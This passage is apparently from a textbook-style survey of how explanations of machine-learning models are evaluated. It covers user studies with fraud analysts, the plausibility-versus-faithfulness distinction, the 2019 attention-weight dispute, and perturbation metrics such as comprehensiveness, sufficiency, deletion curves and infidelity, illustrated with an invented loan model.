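| Decision task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the simplified task, 62% of participants preferred the AI that showed similar meals, but in the decision task 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. The simplified task also did not reveal that people were much better at overruling a mistaken AI when they saw similar meals. A designer who relied on ratings from the decision task would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

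The researchers suspect that mental effort explains the difference. Participants can't predict an AI's decision without studying its explanation, but they can judge a meal without reading the explanation. When the researchers asked another 11 people to think aloud during the decision task, eight preferred the similar meals, as participants had in the simplified task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

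The study shows that evaluating on a simplified task can lead to the wrong conclusion, but not how often this happens. Its decision task was also only moderately realistic, since crowd workers judged photographs with a simulated AI and their decisions had no consequences. Buçinca and colleagues classify the task as application-grounded because ordinary people are the intended users of a nutrition aid.

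### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Even experiments with real experts on a real task can disagree. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts who review online purchases when a model is unsure about them. The analysts first saw only the details of each transaction, then the details with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation. Each explanation listed the six most important features according to one of three feature attribution methods: LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues' method, which fits a small linear model around one input), SHAP or TreeInterpreter.

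Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and a more realistic design. Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, which was the actual rate, rather than the 50% that Jesus and colleagues had used. Analysts could escalate a suspicious case to a senior colleague, as they do at work, and they reviewed 500 transactions under each condition instead of 200 or 300. Amarasinghe and colleagues also added two placebo conditions. One explained the score with randomly chosen features, and the other with irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

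The new design also took account of what mistakes cost. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, their measure works out as

share of revenue lost = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of legitimate orders refused) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders).

Legitimate orders count four times in the denominator because satisfied customers come back. Analysts who approved every order would be 85% accurate, better than the real analysts were under any condition. But if all orders were worth the same, they would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the real analysts lost under any condition.

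| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Seconds per case | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Seconds per case | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
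| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

The score made the analysts faster in both experiments, but less accurate in the first and more accurate in the second. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy in the first experiment. In the second, they did not significantly improve any measure of correctness, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts made similar decisions with placebos and with real explanations.

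The results for explanations conflict less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They describe the gain in the first experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. Jesus and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of about 15 percentage points, and the largest gain over the score alone was 8.7. SHAP had a behavioural value of +8.7 points compared with the score alone and −2.3 points compared with the transaction details alone, and neither difference was statistically significant. Neither experiment provides reliable evidence that explanations made the analysts' decisions more accurate.

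It is unclear why the results for the score differ, because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several parts of the design at once and the analysts had already taken part in a similar experiment. Both teams also introduced the score and the explanations in a fixed order, so practice could explain some of the differences. There were only three analysts, though the company had no others for this work. Still, a bank that copied the first design might have discarded a useful score, even though its experiment used real experts, data and tasks.

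### Formal scores and human understanding

Baer and colleagues tested whether a functionally grounded measure, correctness (their term for faithfulness), predicts how well people understand a model. Estimates of correctness for a real model depend on the metric, so they simulated both the data and the AI. Each participant saw a randomly wandering line with a peak or a valley added somewhere along it. The AI answered A for a peak and B for a valley, and a heat map showed where to look. The random line had peaks and valleys of its own, so the added one was hard to find without the heat map.

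The researchers then shifted the heat map so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region, with about 50 people at each level. After 20 practice questions with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer to 20 more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 69% of the time with fully correct explanations, 62.5% at the 85% level, 54% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%.

The correctness of explanations affected how well people performed, but not in proportion to the score. Reducing correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, because people were already close to guessing at 70%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain. Only 14 of the 51 people who saw fully correct explanations could describe the pattern the AI used. If these results hold for real models, raising a correctness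 score from 55% to 70% may not help anyone. Baer and colleagues also review three earlier studies that compared real explanation methods on images. None found that correctness metrics reliably predicted how well people performed.

Formal scores for counterfactuals also predict people's opinions poorly. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 laypeople to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven common metrics. Only one metric correlated significantly with overall quality across the three datasets, and the correlation was weak (r = 0.31). That metric measures how much closer the altered case is to real examples of its new category than to those of any other. The other six had correlations of less than 0.1, and combining metrics helped little. With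 only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so it may have missed moderate ones. It also measured only whether people liked the explanations, not whether they could use them.

### What user studies reward

One objection to relying on people is that they favor explanations that are simple or say what they expect. The psychological evidence that Miller collected supports this, and Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves suggest that experts may prefer a model that confirms what they already know. The fraud analysts were certain of their decisions 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME, yet LIME did not improve those decisions. One analyst said in an interview that they stopped using explanations that did not make sense, which could lead them to ignore an accurate explanation of a strange model.

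The objection is strong against ratings and forced choice, but weaker against experiments that measure performance. Preferring ingredient lists doesn't make people better at using them to catch the AI's mistakes. People also don't always prefer simplicity. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that their participants favoured counterfactuals with fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but more comprehensive ones for obesity. Performance can still mislead. If a model is usually right, a persuasive but false explanation could improve people's decisions just by making them follow the model more often.

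Defenders of user studies can reply that a formal score is useless if nobody has tested it with people. This is persuasive for claims about usefulness. A bank can't show that attributions help its loan officers by counting features, and the results of Baer and Liedeker and their colleagues give it little reason to assume that a better score means a more useful explanation. The reply goes too far for claims about the model itself. A regulator who suspects that f penalises older applicants needs to know whether the attribution for age is accurate. Better decisions by loan officers would not establish that, so the regulator has to test the attribution against f.

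## Faithful explanations and plausible explanations

The regulator needs an attribution that is right about f, but the applicant may be satisfied with a letter that only sounds right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers must distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They found that many papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with text, confused the two or did not specify which one was being tested. Some researchers call plausibility "persuasiveness", and faithfulness is also called "fidelity", "transparency" and, in Murdoch and colleagues' work, "descriptive accuracy".

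An explanation can have either quality without the other. In these invented examples, f has refused the applicant a loan.

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | f refused her because of her balance, and the explanation names her balance | f refused her because she applied on a Sunday, and the explanation names the day |
| Unfaithful | f refused her because of her age, and the explanation names her balance | f refused her because of her balance, and the explanation names the day |

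The Sunday explanation sounds absurd, but the bank's engineers need to see it most because it exposes an error in f. The asthma rule was a real example of this.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) stresses that a justification can be convincing and correct without being faithful. Some methods make this likely. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns to produce what people would write, which isn't guaranteed to match the calculation of the model being explained.

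### The judge and the convincing explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" here, because the explanation's accuracy has legal consequences.

Suppose the model rates the defendant as high risk because of his postcode, but the explanation cites his four previous convictions. The judge checks the court record, finds four convictions and gives the prediction more weight. The defence lawyer doesn't object to the use of the postcode because she doesn't know it was used. An explanation that made no sense would have made the judge hesitate, and with no explanation she would have been aware that she didn't know the basis for the rating. Experts may be misled too, since Jacovi and Goldberg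 cite research in which experts trusted explanations too readily.

The ranking depends on what people do with the explanation. A judge could also do harm by dismissing a faithful explanation because it sounded odd, though the oddness would give her a reason to investigate. An unfaithful explanation does little damage if nobody treats it as an account of the model, as with a line of text under a film recommendation.

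### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Since the correct explanation is normally unknown, researchers test for properties they think a faithful explanation would have. Jacovi and Goldberg traced the tests they surveyed to three assumptions, and left the validity of those assumptions for later work.

| Assumption | What it states | What it is supposed to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning | Calling a method unfaithful if it explains two such models differently, or if the explanation leads to different decisions from the model's |
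| Prediction | On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar | Calling a method unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs |
| Linearity | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently | Treating a heat map over the input as faithful under certain circumstances |

All three assumptions have counterexamples. For the model assumption, suppose a loan form asks for both age and date of birth. Two models refuse everyone under 21, but one uses the age field and the other calculates age from the date of birth. They make the same decision on every correctly completed form, yet faithful explanations of them would name different fields, so the same predictions don't imply the same reasoning. It is much safer to infer different reasoning from different predictions. If a stand-in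 decision tree approves someone whom f refuses, the tree cannot be reasoning as f does in that case, so low fidelity is evidence against a stand-in.

The prediction assumption fails for the bank with two rules, one for applicants who earn less than $60,000 and another for everyone else. Take two people with $20,000 in their accounts and no missed payments, one earning $59,900 and the other $60,100. Both score 80, the first because of her balance (20 + 3 × 20) and the second because of her payment record (80 − 10 × 0). A faithful explanation has to change completely between them, but a test based on the assumption would penalize it for changing. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) raises the same objection for neural networks, which compress a complicated calculation into a few possible labels. When researchers alter a text until the attribution changes but the label doesn't,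 they may have changed the model's reasoning, in which case the attribution was right to change.

The linearity assumption, that each part of the input contributes independently to the output, can fail. A lending model might refuse anyone with a missed payment or a bankruptcy. If an applicant has both, deleting either record alone changes nothing, so each seems unimportant, but deleting both gets her the loan. Independent scores for the two records can't describe this. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) calls the assumption restrictive and vague, but the most common tests still rely on it. In these tests, researchers remove the words that an explanation ranks highest, or keep only those words, and see whether the output changes. Two standard measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, quantify these effects.

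### Random highlights that improve decisions

Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to argue that users' better decisions are not evidence of an explanation's faithfulness. An imaginary system answers questions about a text and highlights the parts that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others, so they make better decisions.

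Suppose the system answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and highlights punctuation on exactly the 20 it gets wrong. Someone who always follows the system gets 80 right. Someone who reverses its answer whenever it highlights punctuation gets all 100 right, even though none of the highlights accurately explains how the model reached its answer.

The example shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call users' performance "unrelated to faithfulness", which is too strong. A doctor who saw the asthma rule could have overruled the model because the rule was faithful. Users can perform better because an explanation is faithful or because it happens to look better when the model is right, and the improvement alone is not enough to tell which.

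The imaginary system also needs information about when the model is wrong. Its highlights warn users of the model's errors, and anyone who could build it could reverse the wrong answers instead. Real methods don't have this information, though their output might reflect some of it by accident, for instance if attributions look more scattered when the model's confidence is low. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between plausibility and the model's accuracy would help users to some extent. How often such a correlation occurs is an empirical question. Amarasinghe and colleagues' study of fraud analysts provides no example, since randomly chosen features made almost no difference to the analysts' accuracy.

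Even random highlights could pass a forward-simulation test. A participant who knows the correct answer and sees highlighted punctuation can infer that the model gave the other answer. But they would struggle to predict how deleting a highlighted word would affect the model's answer, because the highlights carry no information about that. A test that asks about altered inputs is therefore harder to pass by accident.

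### Whether people have a place in measuring faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be measured without human judgements of an explanation's quality. Anyone able to judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human-provided labels, such as the words an annotator marks as the reason for the correct answer. These labels reflect what the model should have done, but an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

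The rule is right about ratings. Doctors would probably have given the asthma rule a low rating, and a label based on medical knowledge would have contradicted it.

The argument for the rule has a gap, however. People sometimes understand a model without the explanation being tested, because they built the model for that purpose. For example, engineers can train a model with a known flaw and check whether an explanation method reveals it. They are then judging the method by what they know about the model rather than by their opinion of the explanation.

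Forward simulation is harder to reconcile with the rule, though Jacovi and Goldberg themselves cite it as a way to measure fidelity when an explanation isn't a program that can be run. People predict the model's output, and researchers compare those predictions with the actual output. This is consistent with the rule only if the rule applies to opinions about explanations and not to every use of human participants. Even then, participants' own beliefs can affect the result. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores the explanation and answers every question correctly will predict 90% of its outputs.

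Researchers can correct for this by measuring the gain over a condition without explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for example, an observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a slightly different one, with and without the explanation. The rule is best read as barring researchers from asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, or from grading it by what those people would have said.

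### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. These models read a text and produce a list of numbers, hₜ, for each word t. An attention layer then gives each word a weight, αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ. People often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented the result as an explanation.

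Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, began by comparing attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in output when they removed the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of about 0.44 with the gradient and 0.34 with removal. For posts about baseball, the figures were 0.07 and 0.06. These models used a recurrent network, which passes information from word to word. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a component that processes each word separately, τ with the gradient rose to about 0.67 for the film reviews and 0.79 for the baseball posts.

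DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suggest in *ERASER* that this is probably because a recurrent network mixes information from the surrounding words into each hₜ, so a large weight at position t does not necessarily mean that word t itself matters.

Jain and Wallace then kept every hₜ fixed and shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. In many cases the output hardly changed, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. Finally, they searched for the set of weights for each text that differed most from the original while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the model's score was 0.01 with both sets. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed about 0.69,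 and often found alternatives close to that limit. One exception was hospital notes on patients with diabetes, where moving the weights changed the output, probably because a few words are enough to indicate the answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the comparison with other measures but not the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and chosen new ones for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides an explanation, not the only one. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so it is unsurprising that many ways of weighting them lead to the same single number.

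They ran four experiments of their own. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives that it finds) and has a maximum of 1.

In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first gave every word the same attention weight and retrained the models. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a dataset of news articles. They dropped both of their news datasets because the models barely needed attention there, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

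Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For short film-review sentences (the SST dataset), the attention weights stayed much the same. For hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights varied a lot, so the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found there are less remarkable.

The third experiment used a simpler model that sees each word on its own, without its neighbours. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave this model weights from various sources and measured its F1:

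| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| An adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial model came from the fourth experiment. Instead of choosing new weights text by text, they trained a whole second model, a, to imitate the original, b, while attending to different words. Training minimised

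difference between the predictions of a and b − λ × difference between their attention weights,

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on making the weights differ. On all four remaining datasets, they found adversaries that performed about as well as the original with an average divergence above 0.4. Such models therefore exist, but their weights were less extreme than the alternatives Jain and Wallace had found. The table uses adversaries with more divergent weights, and on three of the four datasets those weights were much less useful to the simpler model than the original ones.

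Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether people want plausible or faithful explanations. They thought attention could still provide plausible ones, but that the existence of adversarial attention distributions should make anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" cautious.

The experiments differ in how directly they test faithfulness. The adversary is evidence against attention only under the model assumption. Without that assumption, two models that make the same predictions may work differently, and each set of weights could be faithful to its own model. The experiment with the simpler model measures success against the correct answers, so it shows that the original weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but not that the original model depended on those words. Shuffling provides the most direct evidence, because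 if moving the weights around leaves the output unchanged when everything else stays fixed, a map of the weights is a poor explanation of that output. However, a trained model might never produce the shuffled weights.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) set a lower standard, asking only whether the attention weights show which of the hₜ matter, regardless of how the network computed them. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed changes to attention that would make it easier to interpret, but also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about attention when other methods already measure the importance of inputs. The 2019 experiments used small networks with one attention layer, so their figures don't apply to current language models, which have many.

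### Measuring agreement with human rationales

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the parts of each text that support the correct answer, and proposed scoring a model's rationales by how well they match those parts.

In the invented review "A thin plot, but the lead actor is brilliant throughout", an annotator marks "lead actor is brilliant" as the reason for calling it positive, and the model's rationale is "actor is brilliant throughout". Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of words the two share divided by the number that appear in either, here 3/5 = 0.6. DeYoung and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a match and calculate an F1 score from the matches. They also calculate F1 word by word. Three of the model's four words are marked, and three of the four marked words are in its rationale,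 so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75.

If the rationale were only "is brilliant throughout", IOU would be 2/5 = 0.4, which would not count as a match. Word-level F1 would still be 0.57, because precision would be 2/3 and recall 1/2. The same rationale can therefore look quite different under the two measures.

An attribution ranks words instead of selecting them, so they score it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Suppose an attribution ranks the words "brilliant", "actor", "thin", "lead", "is", and then the rest. The four marked words are in positions 1, 2, 4 and 5. Precision at those positions is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/5. The average of these, a common estimate of the area, is 0.89. A random ranking scores roughly the share of words that are marked, so a score is hard to interpret without that baseline.

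A high overlap with the words annotators marked may only show that the model is right. Two models could have perfectly faithful rationales, with each model using exactly the marked words when its answer is correct and entirely different words when it is wrong. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their average overlap scores are 0.9 and 0.6. The rationales are equally faithful, and the scores differ only because one model is more accurate. A method could also get a perfect score by learning to predict what annotators mark, without using the model at all.

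An accurate model's rationales don't necessarily overlap with human ones either. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model in which one part selects words and another classifies the text using only those words. With no training on human rationales, it classified film reviews with an F1 of 0.920, but its IOU F1, which measures overlap with human rationales, was 0.012. They treat the model's rationales as faithful by construction because the second part sees only the selected words. However, this claim only covers which words the second part used. The first part may have already computed an answer and selected words that signal it, and the rationale would not reveal this.

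One study compared how closely attributions agreed with annotators to how much the model's confidence dropped, on average, when the highest-ranked words were removed. Its datasets included one of film reviews and one of medical trial reports.

| Ranking | Medical trials: AUPRC | Medical trials: drop in confidence | Film reviews: AUPRC | Film reviews: drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | 0.417 | 0.129 |
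| Gradient | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.014 | −0.001 | 0.259 | 0.058 |

Attention agreed best with people on both datasets, but removing the words it ranked highest had less effect than removing those the gradient or LIME ranked highest. The contrast was larger on the medical trials, but the evidence there is weaker because the model performed poorly, with an F1 of 0.429. The two qualities don't always conflict, since LIME came first on both measures on two other datasets, one for checking claims and one for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

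Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, tested newer methods and found a similar trade-off between agreement with annotators and the effect of removing the highlighted text. Explanations that link pairs of phrases, such as a claim and the evidence for it, did best on most of the properties she tested.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers mostly used tests to show that a method was unfaithful by finding a case where it failed. They considered this unproductive because, like Rudin, they held that an explanation that approximates a model must be wrong somewhere, so a determined critic will always find such a case. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for a formal way to say that a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice.

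They suggested two ways to grade faithfulness. Researchers could grade a method by model and task, since it might be reliable for film reviews but not for question answering. They could also grade it by region of the input space, down to single inputs. For the bank with two rules, attributions might be trustworthy for applicants who earn $30,000 to $50,000 but doubtful for those who earn close to $60,000. The bank could then use the attributions for the first group and warn its loan officers that those for the second may be wrong.

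By 2026 researchers largely measured faithfulness as a matter of degree. Sun describes tests that record shifts in the probabilities of a model's answers, whereas earlier tests recorded only whether the answer changed. She also describes scores that researchers normalise so that they can compare models. Deciding what counts as faithful enough has proved harder, partly because Jacovi and Goldberg left the practical details open. Sun still describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem. When she and her colleagues trained language models to make their written reasoning more faithful on one measure, the models did not consistently improve on others. She also found that word highlights with high faithfulness scores did not necessarily show clearly how a model had used the documents supplied to it. A bank that wants to rely on a score should therefore obtain it with its own model,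 on the kind of question it expects the explanations to answer.

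## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

If an applicant's debt mattered to her refusal, removing the debt from her application should change the model's score. Most tests of faithfulness for feature attributions and rationales use this idea. An evaluator changes the features that an explanation names, reruns the model, and compares the change in the score with what the explanation implies. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) call this the most widely used approach to evaluating explanations in *F-Fidelity*. It needs no human annotators, and its basic form needs only the model's outputs.

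Most models can't accept an input with parts missing, so the evaluator has to replace whatever she removes. The replacement, which researchers call a baseline, might be a grey or black patch in a photograph, a special blank token in a text, or a typical value on a loan form.

### Features the model needs and features that suffice

Suppose the bank's model gives every application a refusal score between 0 and 1 that depends on three facts: a recent missed payment (P), an earlier default (D) and high debt (H). To remove a fact, the evaluator changes the form to show a clean record on that point. These invented scores cover every combination:

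| Facts on the form | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| H | 0.20 |
| P | 0.65 |
| D | 0.65 |
| P and D | 0.70 |
| P and H | 0.88 |
| D and H | 0.88 |
| P, D and H | 0.90 |

P and D largely duplicate each other. Either one raises the score sharply, but adding the other as well makes little difference.

An applicant with all three facts against her scores 0.90. One explanation gives her high debt as the reason, and another gives the missed payment. The ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues, whose human annotations serve to measure plausibility, also includes two measures of faithfulness for rationales like these. If s is the score for the model's original decision and R is the rationale, then

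comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the reason for a decision should weaken the decision, and low sufficiency, because the reason alone should nearly reproduce it.

| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
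| Missed payment | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

High debt is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, and the missed payment is better by sufficiency. Both results are correct. Removing the missed payment barely lowers this applicant's score because her earlier default keeps it high, but adding a missed payment to an otherwise clean application raises the score most of the way to 0.90. A letter that says "we refused you because of a missed payment" could therefore mean that the missed payment was necessary for the refusal or that it was sufficient. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a rationale does not specify which is meant.

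The result also depends on the length of the rationale. If each explanation names two facts, removing P and D lowers the score by 0.70, but removing H and P lowers it by only 0.25. High debt was the best single fact by comprehensiveness, but the best pair doesn't include it. When an explanation is a ranking of words, DeYoung and colleagues therefore take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They considered their metrics a reasonable way to compare specific aspects of interpretability, but said measuring faithfulness needed more research.

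### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion extend the same idea to a whole ranking. For deletion, the evaluator removes features one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest, and plots the score after each step. For insertion, the evaluator starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order. In the original version for images, deletion sets pixels to zero, and insertion starts with a blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so the area under the curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

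For the refused applicant, the order P, D, H gives deletion scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.20 and 0.10. The area under these points is 0.53 when they are joined with straight lines and the width of the graph is scaled to 1. The order H, P, D gives 0.90, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.10, with an area of 0.62. For insertion, the areas are 0.62 for P, D, H and 0.53 for H, P, D. The ranking that starts with the missed payment is therefore better on both curves. The ranking that starts with high debt is worse than a random order, which averages 0.61 on both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also compares the curves with a random order, and warns that both curves depend on the baseline.

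Evaluators differ over what to plot. *DeepFaith* (2025), which brings together ten faithfulness metrics, lists versions that use the difference between the old and new scores and versions that use their ratio. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 is larger than a fall from 0.20 to 0.05 as a difference but smaller as a ratio, so the choice can affect which method looks best on average over many applicants. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at each of 20 steps and records how often the model's answer flips. With this measure, a large area under the curve is good for deletion and bad for insertion, the reverse of the usual reading. Counting flips also misses changes that do not flip the answer, such as a fall in the score from 0.90 to 0.55 when the boundary between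 two answers is 0.50.

### Attributions that match the score changes

Explanation infidelity measures how well the numbers in a feature attribution account for changes in the score. If φ is the list of attributions and I is the change that the evaluator subtracts from the input, then

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

The term φ · I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and adds up the results. When features are either present or absent, it is the sum of the removed features' attributions. Infidelity is therefore the average squared difference between the drop in score that the attributions imply and the actual drop, so lower is better.

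The simplest attribution for the refused applicant removes each fact by itself and records the drop: 0.02 for P, 0.02 for D and 0.20 for H. A common alternative is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. It starts from a clean application, adds the facts one at a time, credits each fact with the rise it causes, and averages over every possible order:

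| Order | Credit to P | Credit to D | Credit to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, D, H | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| P, H, D | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| D, P, H | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| D, H, P | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| H, P, D | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| H, D, P | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.177 |

In general, for d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [k! (d − k − 1)! / d!] × [s(S with i) − s(S)],

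where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, and k is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score, here 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The one-at-a-time drops add up to only 0.24, because removing either P or D has less effect while the other remains. SHAP, one of the methods in the studies of fraud analysts, uses Shapley values. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo have proposed a version for choosing the reasons to put in refusal letters.

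Which attribution has the lower infidelity depends on what the evaluator removes. If she removes one fact at a time, the one-at-a-time drops match perfectly by construction and have an infidelity of 0. The Shapley values have an infidelity of

[(0.312 − 0.02)² + (0.312 − 0.02)² + (0.177 − 0.20)²] / 3 ≈ 0.057.

If she removes all three facts together, the score falls by 0.80. The Shapley values add up to exactly 0.80, so their infidelity is 0, while the one-at-a-time drops add up to 0.24, which gives an infidelity of (0.24 − 0.80)² ≈ 0.314.

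Faithfulness correlation is less strict, since it asks only whether the attributions and the score changes rise and fall together. The evaluator removes random groups of n features and calculates

correlation between (sum of the attributions in the group) and (drop in the score).

With groups of one, the correlation is +1 for the one-at-a-time drops and −1 for the Shapley values, which give the most credit to the two features whose removal lowers the score least. With groups of two, removing P and D lowers the score by 0.70 and removing either other pair lowers it by 0.25, so the correlation is +1 for the Shapley values and −1 for the one-at-a-time drops. The correlations are this extreme because there are only three features and two are interchangeable, but the reversal shows how much the result can depend on the group size, n.

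Shanklin and colleagues sort the common metrics into three groups by what an explanation must do to score well. The table uses their grouping and adds deletion.

| Demand | Metric | What the evaluator calculates | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers match the score changes | Infidelity | Average squared gap between implied and actual drops | Lower |
| | Faithfulness correlation | Correlation between implied and actual drops | Higher |
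| The model needs the named features | Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x without R) | Higher |
| | Deletion | Area under the curve of scores as top features go | Lower |
| | Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Average drop after replacing the top 0, 1, 2, … features with random values | Higher |
| | Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Average size of the change after adding noise to the top features | Higher |
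| The named features suffice | Sufficiency | s(x) − s(R alone) | Lower |
| | Insertion | Area under the curve of scores as top features return | Higher |
| | Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | Average size of the change after adding noise to all the other features | Lower |

They also prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank a different one of the same three attributions of one decision as best. The model in their proof has only four features, and adding a feature never lowers its score, so the conflict can arise even in an ordinary model. Whether each metric works as intended is a separate question from what could justify choosing one over another.

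### Inputs unlike the training data

All eight versions of the loan application describe people the bank might meet, but removing features often produces much less realistic inputs. A photograph with thousands of grey dots, or a review reduced to three words and a row of blanks, may resemble nothing in the training data. The model's score may then drop because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the missing features are important.

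Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, which reached 63.53%. Most of the information the task required was still in the remaining 10% of the pixels, but the original network could not use it.

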